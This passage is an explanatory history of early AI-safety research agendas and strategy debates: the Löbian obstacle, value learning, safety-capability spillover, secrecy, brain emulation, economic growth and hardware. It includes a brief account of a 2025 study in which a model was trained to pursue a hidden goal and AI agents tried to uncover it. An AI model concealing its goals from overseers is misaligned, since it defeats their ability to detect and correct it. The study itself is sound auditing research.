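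The Institute cited several precedents. People had long talked loosely about information before Claude Shannon defined a way to measure it in 1948. In his theory, learning that an event of probability p has happened provides log₂(1/p) bits of information, so a fair coin toss provides one bit and a one-in-eight event provides three. Andrey Kolmogorov similarly defined the complexity of a string as the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros are simple because a very short program can print them, while printing a million random digits takes a program about as long as the digits themselves. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the average value of some utility function.

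These examples show that a vague idea can be made exact, but they were chosen from the successes. Shannon got his measure by leaving out what messages mean, which was fine for designing telephone systems. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't determine what anyone should want, and it doesn't apply to the tea drinker, whose preferences break its conditions. If mathematicians formalised human values by leaving out the awkward parts, they might leave out something people care about.

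Another precedent, closer to the Institute's own work, began with the writer Douglas Hofstadter, who argued informally that sufficiently similar reasoners should cooperate even when each could gain by cheating. Moshe Tennenholtz turned this into a theory of programs that can read each other's code. According to *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), a later team that included Yudkowsky and Herreshoff designed programs that cooperate when they can prove certain facts about their opponents, and that cheats cannot exploit. This work improves on the informal argument, but it concerns what an agent should do given its goals and leaves open where the goals come from.

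### The objection from machine learning

Much of this research assumes an agent with an explicit utility function, and the Löbian obstacle in its original form assumes an agent that acts on proofs. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks. Their developers adjust billions of numbers until the network's outputs score well, and nobody writes down a utility function for the finished system. Bill Hibbard raised an early form of this objection in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), observing that AI had recently succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning.

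Muehlhauser's 2011 list asked whether only a transparent AI with a utility function could be safe, because the behaviour of other kinds would be hard to predict. The assumption that AI would be of this kind was therefore partly advice about what to build. AI companies did not take the advice, so the question became whether the theory was still useful for the systems they built.

Soares and Fallenstein gave the best argument for working on theory first, using the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described how a machine could do it in principle, by searching the tree of possible moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers who understand it know what their shortcuts approximate, so they can judge them. Soares and Fallenstein wanted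 a theory of ideal agents to serve the same purpose in AI. They accepted that practice often comes before theory, but argued that theory has to come first when mistakes could be catastrophic.

This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the research merely because real systems are not ideal agents, but it is a weaker defence of the particular theories. A chess program searches part of Shannon's tree, whereas nobody has shown a comparable connection between theorems about ideal agents and what happens inside a large neural network. Programmers can also discover a bad shortcut in a chess program when it loses games, which does little harm. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that explaining why a practical system would solve the ideal problem had to wait until such systems existed.

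Of the Institute's old questions, those about self-modification are closest to current practice. Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical "Gödel machine" rewrites its code only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. Working systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine also modify their own source code, but they keep the versions that do best on benchmarks. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) points out that higher benchmark scores do not by themselves establish that a system is safe, or that it has improved outside the test conditions. Benchmarks are a practical substitute for proof, but they do not give the assurance the Institute wanted. If a new version behaves dangerously in one situation in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random situations has about a 90% chance of missing it.

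### Solved, reformulated and dropped by 2026

None of these problems had a general solution by 2026. Researchers had made the most progress on the Löbian obstacle, mainly by changing the question.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) replaced proof with probability, following Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They asked when an agent would have no reason to modify itself. Their agents use Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, under which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face.

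The easy case is an agent that chooses its response to every possible situation in a single calculation. If only its outward behaviour affects the results, any plan in which it rewrites itself is matched by an equally good plan in which it doesn't, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. But this hardly counts as trust, because the agent has already worked out everything it will ever do.

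A more realistic agent decides as each situation arises, so it can fail to cooperate with itself. In one example, an agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and chooses again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too and get only $5. An agent with this problem might well want to change how it decides.

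Demski and colleagues proved that an agent of this kind has no reason to modify itself if it avoids such traps and meets several other conditions. One is that each modification may change only one of the agent's responses. Another is that the agent must estimate the value of its own later choice without knowing what it will choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They consider these assumptions strong, describe the results as sketches, and say that such theorems are far from offering significant practical advice. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the condition on estimating later choices by allowing an error that averages out to zero as the agent learns.

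Other researchers have found that the difficulty extends beyond the Institute's original example. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves in this way, and proposes two replacements. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no program can correctly certify every possible self-improvement. The proof doesn't rule out a cautious checker that approves some safe changes and rejects everything it can't verify. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces full certification with approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

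Much of the problem may also be avoidable. A reader commenting on *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's request for help with this research, preferred to study AI whose basic learning method stays fixed while its abilities grow. Like Weaver's restriction, this would make trust easier to establish, but it would protect people only as long as developers kept to it.

In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein restated the ontological crisis as "ontology identification". Suppose an AI's goal is to make diamond, which its makers define as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms, but the AI has learned a model of the world in completely different terms. Its makers need a way to find the diamonds in that model. This version fits neural networks better than de Blanc's does, because developers never write a network's original ontology by hand. De Blanc's method compares two models that can both be inspected, so it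 offers little help when the only model is inside a network and hard to inspect.

The search for a formula for human values largely gave way to "value learning", in which an AI infers what people want from examples. AI companies now do something like this when they train models on human judgments. Soares and Fallenstein warned that an AI that learned from pictures of happy people might conclude that humans value human-shaped things that look happy, and build large numbers of smiling puppets. They wanted systems that would notice what the examples left unclear and ask about it. They still classed moral uncertainty as a philosophical problem, so the hoped-for shift from philosophy to mathematics had not happened there.

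The Institute dropped some of Muehlhauser's questions from its main agenda. The 2014 version has no section on how to value outcomes in an infinite universe and mentions confining an AI only briefly. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that they could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, and that nobody could safely leave to an AI.

One of the problems they kept was logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims one has not yet proved or disproved. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published a substantial partial answer called logical induction, a method of forming beliefs that a gambler with limited computing power cannot easily exploit. Demski and colleagues build on it but find that it does not yet support a satisfactory updateless decision theory. Soares and Fallenstein had conceded that a good theory of logical uncertainty might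 help people build more intelligent AI of any kind, safe or not.

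## Cases where safety and capability are hard to separate

Other items on the Institute's agenda besides logical uncertainty could also help people build unsafe AI. Muehlhauser and Salamon's advice assumes that a funder can tell research that lowers risk from research that raises it. But often the same work does both, and the funder has to judge which effect is larger. The Institute's staff and their readers argued about which was larger for Friendly AI theory, brain emulation, human enhancement, economic growth and computer hardware.

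### Spillover from Friendly AI theory

In his December 2011 list of questions, Muehlhauser asked which of the others people could safely discuss. He conceded that most work on safe architectures, if finished, would bring both friendly and unfriendly AI closer, and would make unfriendly AI in particular easier to build. A machine that can rewrite itself without breaking is useful whatever its goal. But he also thought that nobody could build a Friendly AI without this work, a point he took from Daniel Dewey. If careful people left it undone, the only superhuman AI anyone could build would be unfriendly.

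This shows that somebody must do the work before a Friendly AI can exist, but not that doing it improves the odds. That depends on the spillover, the capability progress that safety research causes as a side effect. In the invented example, raising safety research from 2 units a year to 2.5 finishes it in year 24, a year ahead of capability research. Suppose each added unit of safety work also yields k units of capability work. Capability research then advances by 4 + 0.5k units a year and takes 100/(4 + 0.5k) years, which is longer than 24 only if k is below one third. At k = 0.5 it takes about 23.5 years. The donor who paid for the extra safety work has then brought AI forward by about a year and a half, and safety research still finishes about half a year after capability research.

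A larger effort can tolerate more spillover. Safety research finishes first only if the added work exceeds the amount in the middle column.

| Capability units per added safety unit (k) | Added safety units a year at break-even | Year when both finish at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 25 |
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 24 |
| 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 10 |
| 5/3 or more | No amount is enough | Never |

The limit of 5/3 is the ratio of the two workloads, 100 to 60. Above it, each added unit of safety work completes a larger share of the capability problem than of the safety problem. A funder could easily miss this, because safety's lag behind capability may still shrink. At k = 2, doubling safety research from 2 units to 4 cuts the lag from five years to two and a half. But AI would arrive in 12.5 years instead of 25, and no further increase in safety research would put safety ahead.

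Nobody had a way to measure k, so people relied on judgment. In 2012 Wei Dai wrote on LessWrong that he had mostly stopped working on decision theory because it seemed to help unfriendly AI as much as Friendly AI. He thought that AIXI, a theoretical design for a general agent, would fail because its decision theory was wrong, and that the people trying to make it practical had not noticed. Publishing a better theory might therefore remove an obstacle that was protecting everyone. Dai also thought that he and his readers made up a large part of the people trying to get decision theory right for AI, so holding back could make a difference. He wanted to suspend the work only until emulated or enhanced people could take it over, or until it was clearly too dangerous to wait for them.

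Vladimir Nesov, another regular contributor, replied that nobody could separate decision theory from the theory of Friendly AI, and that if everyone stopped developing that theory, humanity would lose automatically. He argued that delaying a catastrophe by a few years is only a temporary gain, whereas a working Friendly AI is permanent. So if disaster is otherwise certain, research that offers a 5% chance of avoiding it is worth doing even if it brings the danger ten years closer. Dai replied, in effect, that disaster is not otherwise certain, because better researchers might arrive during those ten years. If losing those years reduces the chance of avoiding disaster by more than the five percentage points the research adds, the research does harm.

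Dai also suggested sorting topics by who could use the results. In the comments on *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies*, he called metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean) and metaphilosophy (the study of how philosophy makes progress) "single use". He thought logical uncertainty, and to a lesser extent decision theory, were "dual use", since they apply equally well to an unfriendly AI. Elsewhere he admitted that spending money on the single-use topics does not advance them much.

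A participant in a 2013 discussion sorted the Institute's own problems in a similar way, and wanted work on transferring human values to an AI to come before work on stable self-improvement, which would make the Löbian obstacle a poor place to begin. In the participant's view, value transfer looked harder, so work on it needed to start earlier. It was also certainly necessary, whereas a cautious AI might modify itself only a few times and not need a general theory of self-improvement. Finally, work on value transfer would be less useful to anyone building an unfriendly AI.

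Whether a particular result helps or harms safety overall depends on whether a builder who ignores safety needs it, and on how soon that builder would have found it anyway. A proof that capability researchers would have discovered a year later can speed them up by a year at most. A result nobody else is looking for could do much more harm, or none if nobody else has a use for it.

### Secrecy

A group can reduce spillover from publication by keeping its results private. Muehlhauser compared the problem to a debate at the time about a scientist who had made a virus that, by one description, "could kill half of humanity". He thought the scientist should not publish, but he found the AI case harder because the dangerous results were also needed for Friendly AI.

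Secrecy also has drawbacks, since a closed group gets less criticism and finds it harder to recruit. Suppose a group working openly adds 0.6 units of safety research a year, and each unit also adds half a unit to capability research. Safety research finishes after 23.1 years and capability research after 23.3. Secrecy cuts the spillover to a tenth of a unit per unit of safety research, but the group's output also falls, to 0.4 units a year. Safety research now takes 25 years and capability research 24.8, so capability research finishes first. If output had fallen only to 0.5, safety research would have finished first by about eight months, compared with about two months when the group worked openly.

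Dai doubted that secrecy would work at all. Unless the group had nearly perfect security, its ideas and code would leak to people who cared less about Friendliness. Even a group that kept its secrets might build an unfriendly AI by accident.

Nesov wanted openness for the moment and secrecy later. He thought the community was too weak to close itself off, its ideas were too feeble to be dangerous, and it had more to gain from openness. A similar view in another thread met the objection that it assumes a final effort by ordinary humans to build a Friendly AI. Openness attracts people who would be valuable in that effort. If they are quite likely to decide against it, much of the benefit disappears and the spillover remains. A group that is unsure has some reason to hold back, because it can publish a secret result later but can't withdraw a published one.

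### Whole brain emulation

Emulation appealed to people who thought Friendly AI was too hard for researchers at the time. In a 2011 conference abstract, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon reported an informal poll at a workshop during the 2009 Singularity Summit, in which the vast majority of participants thought emulation would be a safer route to AGI.

She described three ways emulation might help. People already know a lot about human psychology, so they could choose whom to emulate and design institutions for the emulations in advance. Emulations could run fast and in many copies, which would make later, less humanlike AI easier to monitor. They would also do a lot of thinking for each unit of available computing power, so they could rely on deep theory where human programmers would be tempted to use brute force.

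In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon presented joint work with Carl Shulman and made the argument about speed more concrete. The United States got the atomic bomb four years before anyone else. If a country had a similar lead in emulation, and enough hardware to run its emulations a thousand times faster than a human brain, they would have four thousand years of thinking time to design safety measures. Computers would also seem to the emulations to improve more slowly. Yudkowsky joked that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months, which would feel like 1,500 years to an emulation at that speed.

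Salamon did not think a world of emulations would be stable. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it faster. Someone could save a copy of a worker at a moment of peak productivity and restart it whenever it tired, and a dictator could use the same method to keep people's goals fixed. Copies of a single person might take over, economically or by hacking. If many groups competed instead, they might edit out any human trait that didn't help a worker do its job. The safety case for emulation is therefore that it temporarily puts researchers in a better position to face AGI.

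The dispute was mainly about whether anyone could make emulation come first. Salamon said emulation depended on hardware, brain imaging, and the computational neuroscience needed to interpret the images. Hardware was hard to influence, and she thought computational neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck and the area where more money could help. But progress in all three also speeds up neuromorphic AI. She was least certain about this part of the argument, and concluded only that accelerating emulation was worth investigating.

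A two-day workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit discussed whether to accelerate work on brain emulation. Participants put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14% if AI that doesn't imitate the brain came first, whether or not its makers intended it to be Friendly. Their collective best guess was still that humanity should not accelerate emulation. The deciding reason was that more work on it would, if anything, bring superhuman machine intelligence sooner, which they thought made a good outcome less likely. They acknowledged many shortcomings in how they had collected the estimates, so the 14% is best read as a record of how pessimistic the group was.

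Some invented figures show why the answer was so close. Suppose a good outcome is 14% likely if ordinary AI comes first (the workshop's estimate), 30% likely if emulation does, and 5% likely if neuromorphic AI does. Suppose also that extra money for neuroscience makes ordinary AI ten percentage points less likely to come first. If half of those points go to emulation and half to neuromorphic AI, the overall chance of a good outcome rises by 0.35 points. If only a quarter go to emulation, the chance falls by about 0.28 points. Emulation's share must be 36% to break even, and even above that, a small penalty for earlier arrival could cancel the gain.

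Most of the disagreement is therefore about that share. One reader of the workshop's report could not see why neuromorphic AI would come before emulation, since engineers who know how a neuron works are still far from building a mind. Another answered that evolution has already made neurons suitable for intelligence, that the brain is an example of how to put them together, and that engineers will be able to simulate its simpler parts long before the whole. Shane Legg also thought that the science needed for emulation might produce powerful AI well before any emulation. This reasoning suggests funding research that emulation needs but neuromorphic AI does not. Dai guessed that neuroscience might have more such topics than Friendly AI theory did.

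Dai and Nesov also disagreed about what would change if emulation came first. Nesov pointed out that emulated capability researchers would get thousands of extra years too, so the safety researchers would still lose unless they controlled most of the emulations. Dai thought the race after emulation would be fairer, because a small lead might win it. He added that a group that dominated emulation would have no strong reason to hurry toward AGI. Nesov replied that it might hurry out of stupidity, and took this as a reason to develop enough theory beforehand to make a deliberate delay respectable.

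The idea has returned as people have come to expect AGI sooner. Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) asked whether greatly accelerating emulation or brain-computer interfaces could change which technology arrived first and reduce the risk from unaligned AGI. The organisers of Foresight's later *Neurotechnology Workshop* described neurotechnology as a possible defence against AI and noted that AI was opening new routes for brain research. Emulation therefore becomes more feasible with help from AI, the technology it is supposed to precede.

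### Smarter and more rational people

Dai argued for enhancing people before building AI because he thought there must be a level of intelligence below which people have almost no chance of building a Friendly AI. Humans seemed to him just barely smart enough to build an unfriendly one, and he thought it would be surprising if both kinds required the same level of intelligence. If a Friendly AI needed at least ten people with an IQ of 200, for example, there would be little point in attempting it before enhancing people.

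He also assumed that the risk of building an unfriendly AI by accident first rises and then falls as the builders' intelligence increases, because people of low ability can't build any AI and people of very high ability avoid the mistakes. This is a stronger argument for a large increase in intelligence than for a small one. If humanity is still on the rising side of the curve, a modest improvement would enable more people to build AI before they could make it safe.

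One commenter objected that people build things with accumulated knowledge as well as intelligence, since humans of roughly constant ability invented both windmills and space shuttles. Dai replied that trial and error is enough for a windmill, but a shuttle needs mathematics that some people could never learn. The commenter thought less able people would still succeed, only much more slowly. In a race, though, a slow solution may be as bad as none, so a weaker form of Dai's argument holds even if there is no absolute threshold of ability.

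As a test, another commenter asked whether, if somebody builds a general AI, researchers as able as the mathematician John von Neumann would be at least twice as likely as merely clever ones to make it Friendly. Nobody had evidence either way. Dai expected brilliant people to see the danger more clearly and to find Friendly AI only a little harder to build than unfriendly AI, so they would be less tempted to skip the extra work. A later reader was less sure, because getting such people to care about AI risk is itself an alignment problem.

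In the invented example, if enhancement makes capability research 50% faster from the start, it has to make safety research more than 80% faster for safety to finish first. Enhancement could have a larger effect by changing what people choose to work on. If one in every sixteen capability researchers moved to safety and remained as productive, safety research would rise to 2.25 units a year, capability research would fall to 3.75, and both would finish in 26.7 years. If slightly more researchers moved, safety would finish first.

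The same reasoning applies to the Institute's courses in rationality. The staff hoped that clearer thinking would help safety researchers and their supporters avoid common errors, but capability researchers can take the same courses and get better at their own work. A course that teaches people to finish projects, for instance, could easily be harmful, while one that makes them more willing to follow an argument about risk, and change jobs because of it, is more likely to help. The teachers could have followed their graduates' careers to find out which kind they were running.

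### Economic growth

In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) wrote that he had grown up thinking economic growth accounted for a huge part of human welfare. He still considered this an excellent approximation for a world of steady technological progress, but he had come to suspect that growth was bad for the chances of Friendly AI.

Yudkowsky argued that work on Friendly AI is probably harder to divide among many people than work on unfriendly AI. Unfriendly AI can come from many teams combining many pieces, and it probably gains more from raw computing power. Friendly AI needs mathematical insights that build on one another, so a hundred researchers can't finish in a hundredth of the time. He thought this was especially true of giving the AI the right goals to begin with and of keeping goals stable during self-improvement, which may require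 proving something about the whole system. A richer world can pay for more researchers and computers, which would then help unfriendly AI more. He put the odds at between two and four to one that the safety problems are harder to divide.

*Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a post written in reply, summarizes the reasoning similarly. As a numerical illustration, suppose safety research needs 30 years, 20 of them for steps that must be done in order, so extra resources can shorten only the other ten. Suppose also that capability research needs five years of such steps and 20 years of work that people can divide.

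| Resources for both | Safety finishes | Capability finishes | Which is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 40 years | 45 years | Safety |
| As now | 30 years | 25 years | Capability |
| Twice as much | 25 years | 15 years | Capability |

Doubling everyone's resources speeds up safety research but doubles its lag behind capability research, from five years to ten. If safety research were the easier of the two to divide among researchers, growth would have the opposite effect. One reader asked why there should be any difference, since a friendly and an unfriendly AI might have the same abilities and differ only in their goals. The argument is about the work of building them, and a Friendly AI has to meet extra requirements even if the finished machines are equally capable.

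Other replies concerned the reasons for slow growth. A commenter on *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* pictured a cold war between China and the United States, which would slow both economies but greatly speed up military research. The commenter argued that basic research is such a small part of the world economy that almost any other effect could outweigh the effect of growth. This is a strong objection to using growth figures as a guide, because slow growth would be harmful if a recession closed university mathematics departments but left military laboratories open.

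Growth may also affect how people behave once AI is close. Some commenters expected prosperity to bring better education, better public debate and more patience, which might help influential people cooperate. Others replied more generally that growth brings both dangers and their solutions forward, so it need not change the chance of disaster. That is right if growth speeds up both kinds of research equally, but Yudkowsky had given a reason to think it would not. He and Dai had both thought it obvious that faster growth was bad for Friendly AI, and after the debate both questioned this without giving it up.

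Whether faster economic growth raises or lowers the risk of extinction can depend on the period studied. *Existential risk and economic growth* uses an economic model in which a society devotes more to safety as it becomes richer. A reader noticed that many of its graphs cover hundreds of years, whereas people worried about AI usually think in terms of 20 to 100. Over the first hundred years, faster growth appeared to raise the risk of extinction in the model. The lower risk in later centuries would not help if AI arrives before then.

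Whether faster economic growth helps or hurts AI safety depends on whether safety or capability research is harder to divide among many researchers, whether safety's share of spending rises with income, and what is causing the change in growth. Few donors could affect the growth of the world economy, so the question is more practical for someone choosing a career in economic policy or deciding whether to publicise an idea that would make a country richer.

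### Faster hardware

Yudkowsky and Tomasik both thought that faster computers were harmful on balance, in Tomasik's case partly because of the overhang of unused computing power. Slowing AI software without slowing hardware also increases the overhang. If the price of computing halves every two years and the crucial program arrives ten years late, the same budget will run 32 times as many copies. The delay also gives safety researchers ten more years, enough in the invented example to complete 20 units of work, or a third of the whole problem. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it lets them finish a solution that still works when AI arrives suddenly. If they need to watch AI improve gradually and correct their mistakes along the way, the larger overhang may do more harm than the extra years do good.

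No overhang can form when hardware is the bottleneck. If the first human-level AI needed the largest computer in the world, nobody could run a second copy until somebody built another such computer. Faster hardware would then only make AI arrive sooner. Current systems fall in between, because training a large model takes a huge cluster of chips for months, and the same cluster can then run many copies at once.

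A hardware overhang could be useful if emulation came first. Salamon's example of a four-year lead that becomes four thousand years requires plenty of spare hardware. If computers can barely run one emulation at human speed, the lead stays at four years. People who expect emulation before AGI therefore have a reason to welcome faster chips, while people who expect AGI first have a reason to fear them. Neither group can do much about hardware progress, which Salamon considered the hardest input to change.

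### Human feedback, benchmarks and automated research

The people debating this in 2012 had no deployed general AI to study. Since then, a method that safety researchers helped invent has become part of nearly every commercial chatbot. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted a way to give AI a goal that nobody can write down. They asked people to compare pairs of outputs, trained a network to predict which output a person would prefer, and then adjusted the main system to produce outputs that this network scored highly.

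In 2022, OpenAI applied the method to language models. Human raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model was more useful because it followed instructions better, even though it contained no more knowledge. OpenAI then used the method for ChatGPT, whose success drew a great deal of money into capability research.

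Most of this spillover came through sales rather than a theorem, a route that the discussions of 2012 had hardly considered. An estimate of k based on the technical content alone would have been much too low. It is unclear how much of the spillover to blame on the method, because companies had other ways to make models follow instructions and would probably have found this one before long. Paul Christiano, one of its inventors, later argued that holding it back would at best have created an overhang, in which people underestimated AI systems for longer and the eventual change was more abrupt. His argument could be used to excuse almost any speed-up, a weakness Tomasik saw in similar arguments. But the method also gave safety researchers something to build on when they turned to harder problems.

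Researchers have also examined whether safety tests measure anything distinct from capability. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues used standard capability tests to give each of many models a single score, then checked how closely results on various safety tests correlated with it. For many of the safety tests, the correlation was strong. A company could improve its results on those tests just by building a more capable model, and describe the change as progress on safety. The pattern was different for other tests, including one of knowledge useful for making weapons, on which more capable models looked more dangerous.

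These correlations are useful to a funder who wants to pay for work that capability research won't produce anyway. But they don't measure spillover, because they show that capability improves many safety results, whereas k is how much safety research improves capability. A project could do well on a test unrelated to capability and still produce a technique that every AI company wants. To estimate k, someone would need to trace where capability researchers got their methods and judge how long they would have taken to find them on their own.

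Safety researchers have also begun to use AI in their own work. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a goal without disclosing it, then tested whether AI agents could find the goal by investigating the model. A single investigation usually failed, but combining the findings of many made success more likely. Many workers can share this kind of safety research, contrary to what Yudkowsky expected of the field in general.

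AI may help less with the steps he was worried about. In the invented example with 20 years of consecutive steps, having ten times as many researchers would shorten safety research from 30 years to only 21, but capability research from 25 years to seven. Researchers who thought ten times faster would shorten both in proportion, to three years and two and a half. Automated researchers could be both more numerous and faster, but they also need a way to tell good work from bad. Anthropic's agents were looking for an answer that people had planted, and capability researchers can often check a new idea by running a benchmark, but nobody has a similar check for a theory of what an AI should value.

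## Strategic research and the early rankings of interventions

The debates over brain emulation, economic growth and hardware left several questions open, which made it hard for donors to decide what to fund. Suppose a project is equally likely to raise or lower the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point. Its expected benefit is zero, so a careful donor would not fund it. If a study showed beforehand which effect the project would have, the donor could fund it only if it would help, for an average gain of half a percentage point.

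Muehlhauser and Salamon counted strategic insight as intellectual progress that people should advance early. Without it, nobody could tell which other projects reduced the risk, so donors could not follow the advice to put those projects first.

Muehlhauser used an example from nuclear power to argue that people can usefully study an event that has never happened. In 1975 a team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen published a study of reactor safety for the US government. The team started from a fault, such as a leaking pipe, asked whether each safety system would then work, and multiplied the probabilities along each path to an accident. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but the team found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the danger. In 1979 a valve at Three Mile Island stuck open and let coolant escape. The operators misread the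 situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and the reactor partly melted. According to Muehlhauser, Rasmussen's team had predicted several details of the accident that earlier experts had missed.

The example supports only a limited claim about foresight. Rasmussen's team was good at identifying the likely routes to an accident, but reviewers concluded in 1978 that it had understated the uncertainty in its probabilities. The team could also study existing reactors, with valves and pumps whose failure rates engineers could measure, while nobody in 2012 knew what components a human-level AI would have.

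### The "AI Risk and Opportunity" series

Muehlhauser began his LessWrong series on strategy by arguing that people cannot try several intelligence explosions and keep the one that works best, so they have to predict which actions will help. He wanted to compare raising awareness, forming a Friendly AI team, differential technological development and research on confining AI, and hoped a wide range of readers would contribute.

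The table of contents has six entries: an introduction, a post on what humanity had done about the problem so far, a timeline of early ideas, a list of questions, an analysis using a probability tree, and a post on human intelligence amplification and Friendly AI. It ends with an ellipsis to show that more instalments were to come.

*AI Risk & Opportunity* lists 25 numbered questions, and Muehlhauser asked readers to pick the three to five that looked easiest to make progress on. Some concern facts about AI, such as how hard it is to create a Friendly one. Others concern the people involved, including how to recruit them, how to be sure that a development team will be altruistic, and how much to spend on keeping its work secure. Good answers to three of the questions would have provided a ranking of interventions: which interventions should have priority (question 7), how donors can get the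 most risk reduction for their money (question 9), and how valuable strategy is compared with direct progress on the problem (question 21). Muehlhauser, the Institute's main writer on strategy, still listed all three as open in 2012.

Two questions came with notes on method from Wei Dai. He asked whether some people should look for new strategic ideas while others kept track of the overall picture, since someone doing both might overweight their own ideas. He also wondered whether other fields had a science or art of strategy that the group could copy.

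Muehlhauser considered morphological analysis, which means listing the possible values of every important variable and studying the combinations. He thought it could model the situation in more detail but chose a simple probability tree. A tree takes much less work, because five variables with three possible values each have 243 combinations, whereas an analyst drawing a tree can stop following a branch once its outcome is clear. The probability of any outcome is the product of the probabilities along the path that leads to it.

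Stuart Armstrong, of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, described a calculation of this kind in the comments on the introduction. His colleagues had estimated the chances that AI is possible this century, that it would then improve itself explosively, and that this would end in disaster, among other steps. He could not find the figures, but he remembered that most fell between 20% and 80% and that the product was between 10% and 20%. Experts who disagree moderately about each step can reach widely different totals, since three steps at 50% each give 12.5%, while three at 20% each give less than 1%.

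A tree can still help a donor choose between projects. Suppose, as an invented example, that a good outcome requires a solution to the safety problem to be ready in time and developers to use it. The chance that developers would use a finished solution is 50%. A donor can fund research, which adds two percentage points to the chance that a solution is ready, or outreach to developers, which adds four points to the chance that they use it.

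| Chance that a solution is ready | Gain from research | Gain from outreach | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 points | 0.8 points | Research |
| 25% | 1.0 points | 1.0 points | Equal |
| 30% | 1.0 points | 1.2 points | Outreach |

Outreach becomes more valuable as a solution becomes more likely, because developers can't use a solution that doesn't exist. The better choice depends on whether the chance of a solution is above or below 25%, and nobody could estimate that chance so precisely. But the donor doesn't lose much by choosing wrong, since the two projects are almost equally good when the estimate is close to 25%.

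One reader also objected that Muehlhauser's categories did not correspond to different kinds of technical effort. A Friendly AI might come from years of dedicated theory, or from ordinary AI research plus one fairly simple insight by whoever built it first. A tree that puts both on a single branch can't show which of them a donation would make more likely.

Another commenter argued that a near miss, an AI whose makers had almost succeeded in making it Friendly, might keep people alive in terrible conditions, which would be worse than extinction. A tree whose branches end only in "good" or "bad" omits this possibility. If extinction counts as 0, a good future as 100 and a near miss as −200, then an attempt with a 10% chance of success and a 5% chance of a near miss has an expected value of 0, the same as extinction. Dai thought it was too early to decide against Friendly AI for this reason,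 since many of the relevant questions would become clearer before anyone had to choose. Muehlhauser replied that he was not committed to Friendly AI, let alone to building it with nine researchers in a basement. He was willing to follow the analysis, but it was still far from complete enough to base a decision on.

### Why the analysis stalled

Later in 2012, Dai asked why the Institute and LessWrong had not attracted or produced any good strategists. He had heard that staff had written a lot about strategy but that nobody had managed to make it publishable. Muehlhauser agreed that the work was bogged down. Salamon had left to set up a separate rationality training organisation, and Shulman was on unpaid leave. Muehlhauser's own series had reached the point where each further post would need clear accounts of standard arguments, which hardly anybody had written.

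He also thought strategists were unusually hard to recruit. A mathematician could show their ability quickly by commenting on a formally stated problem. A would-be strategist had to read about 500 pages and talk regularly with the researchers for months before anyone could tell whether they were any good. If the Institute advertised for strategists, he expected many applicants who had thought about the subject for only a month.

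Dai's more basic worry was that the considerations had no common scale. For instance, there was a limit to how confident a small team working in secret could be that its Friendly AI design was correct, and that limit mattered greatly to whether anyone should form such a team. But Dai knew no way to calculate it except by making up a number, and he thought this problem alone could occupy several people for years. Muehlhauser partly agreed. He doubted that filling a tree with invented probabilities would help much, and he said the Institute and its Oxford colleagues were still at the qualitative stage that usually comes before quantitative analysis.

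His answer was to prefer policies that made progress in a promising direction and also produced information, such as how difficult Friendly AI was. This is sensible when the alternatives are hard to compare, but it also favours projects an organisation already wants to do, because participants learn something from almost any project. When Dai asked what the Institute's analysis would recommend, Muehlhauser said he did not know in advance, except that Friendly AI research would probably be among the very important things for humanity to do.

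He resumed the series in 2013 with the post on intelligence amplification. By then the Institute was publishing most of its strategic work in other forms.

### What strategic research produced in 2013

In MIRI's review of its 2013 work, Muehlhauser defined strategic research as work that clarifies how the future is likely to unfold and what people can do now to improve it. He distinguished it from expository research, which organises and explains work already done. Most of MIRI's publications contained some of each. Over the year, MIRI produced eight papers, four book chapters, 23 blog posts with some analysis and 16 interviews with experts.

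The papers included Katja Grace's "Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains", which the Institute commissioned. It followed from an earlier paper by Yudkowsky on the economics of an intelligence explosion. Grace studied how algorithms, the procedures that programs follow, had improved in six areas of computing. Programs can become faster through better chips or better algorithms, and people who want to influence the speed of AI need to know how much each contributes. If a program runs 100 times faster than it did a decade ago, but computers are only ten times faster, better algorithms account for the other factor of ten. Stopping progress in chips would then have prevented only half of the improvement, counted in doublings.

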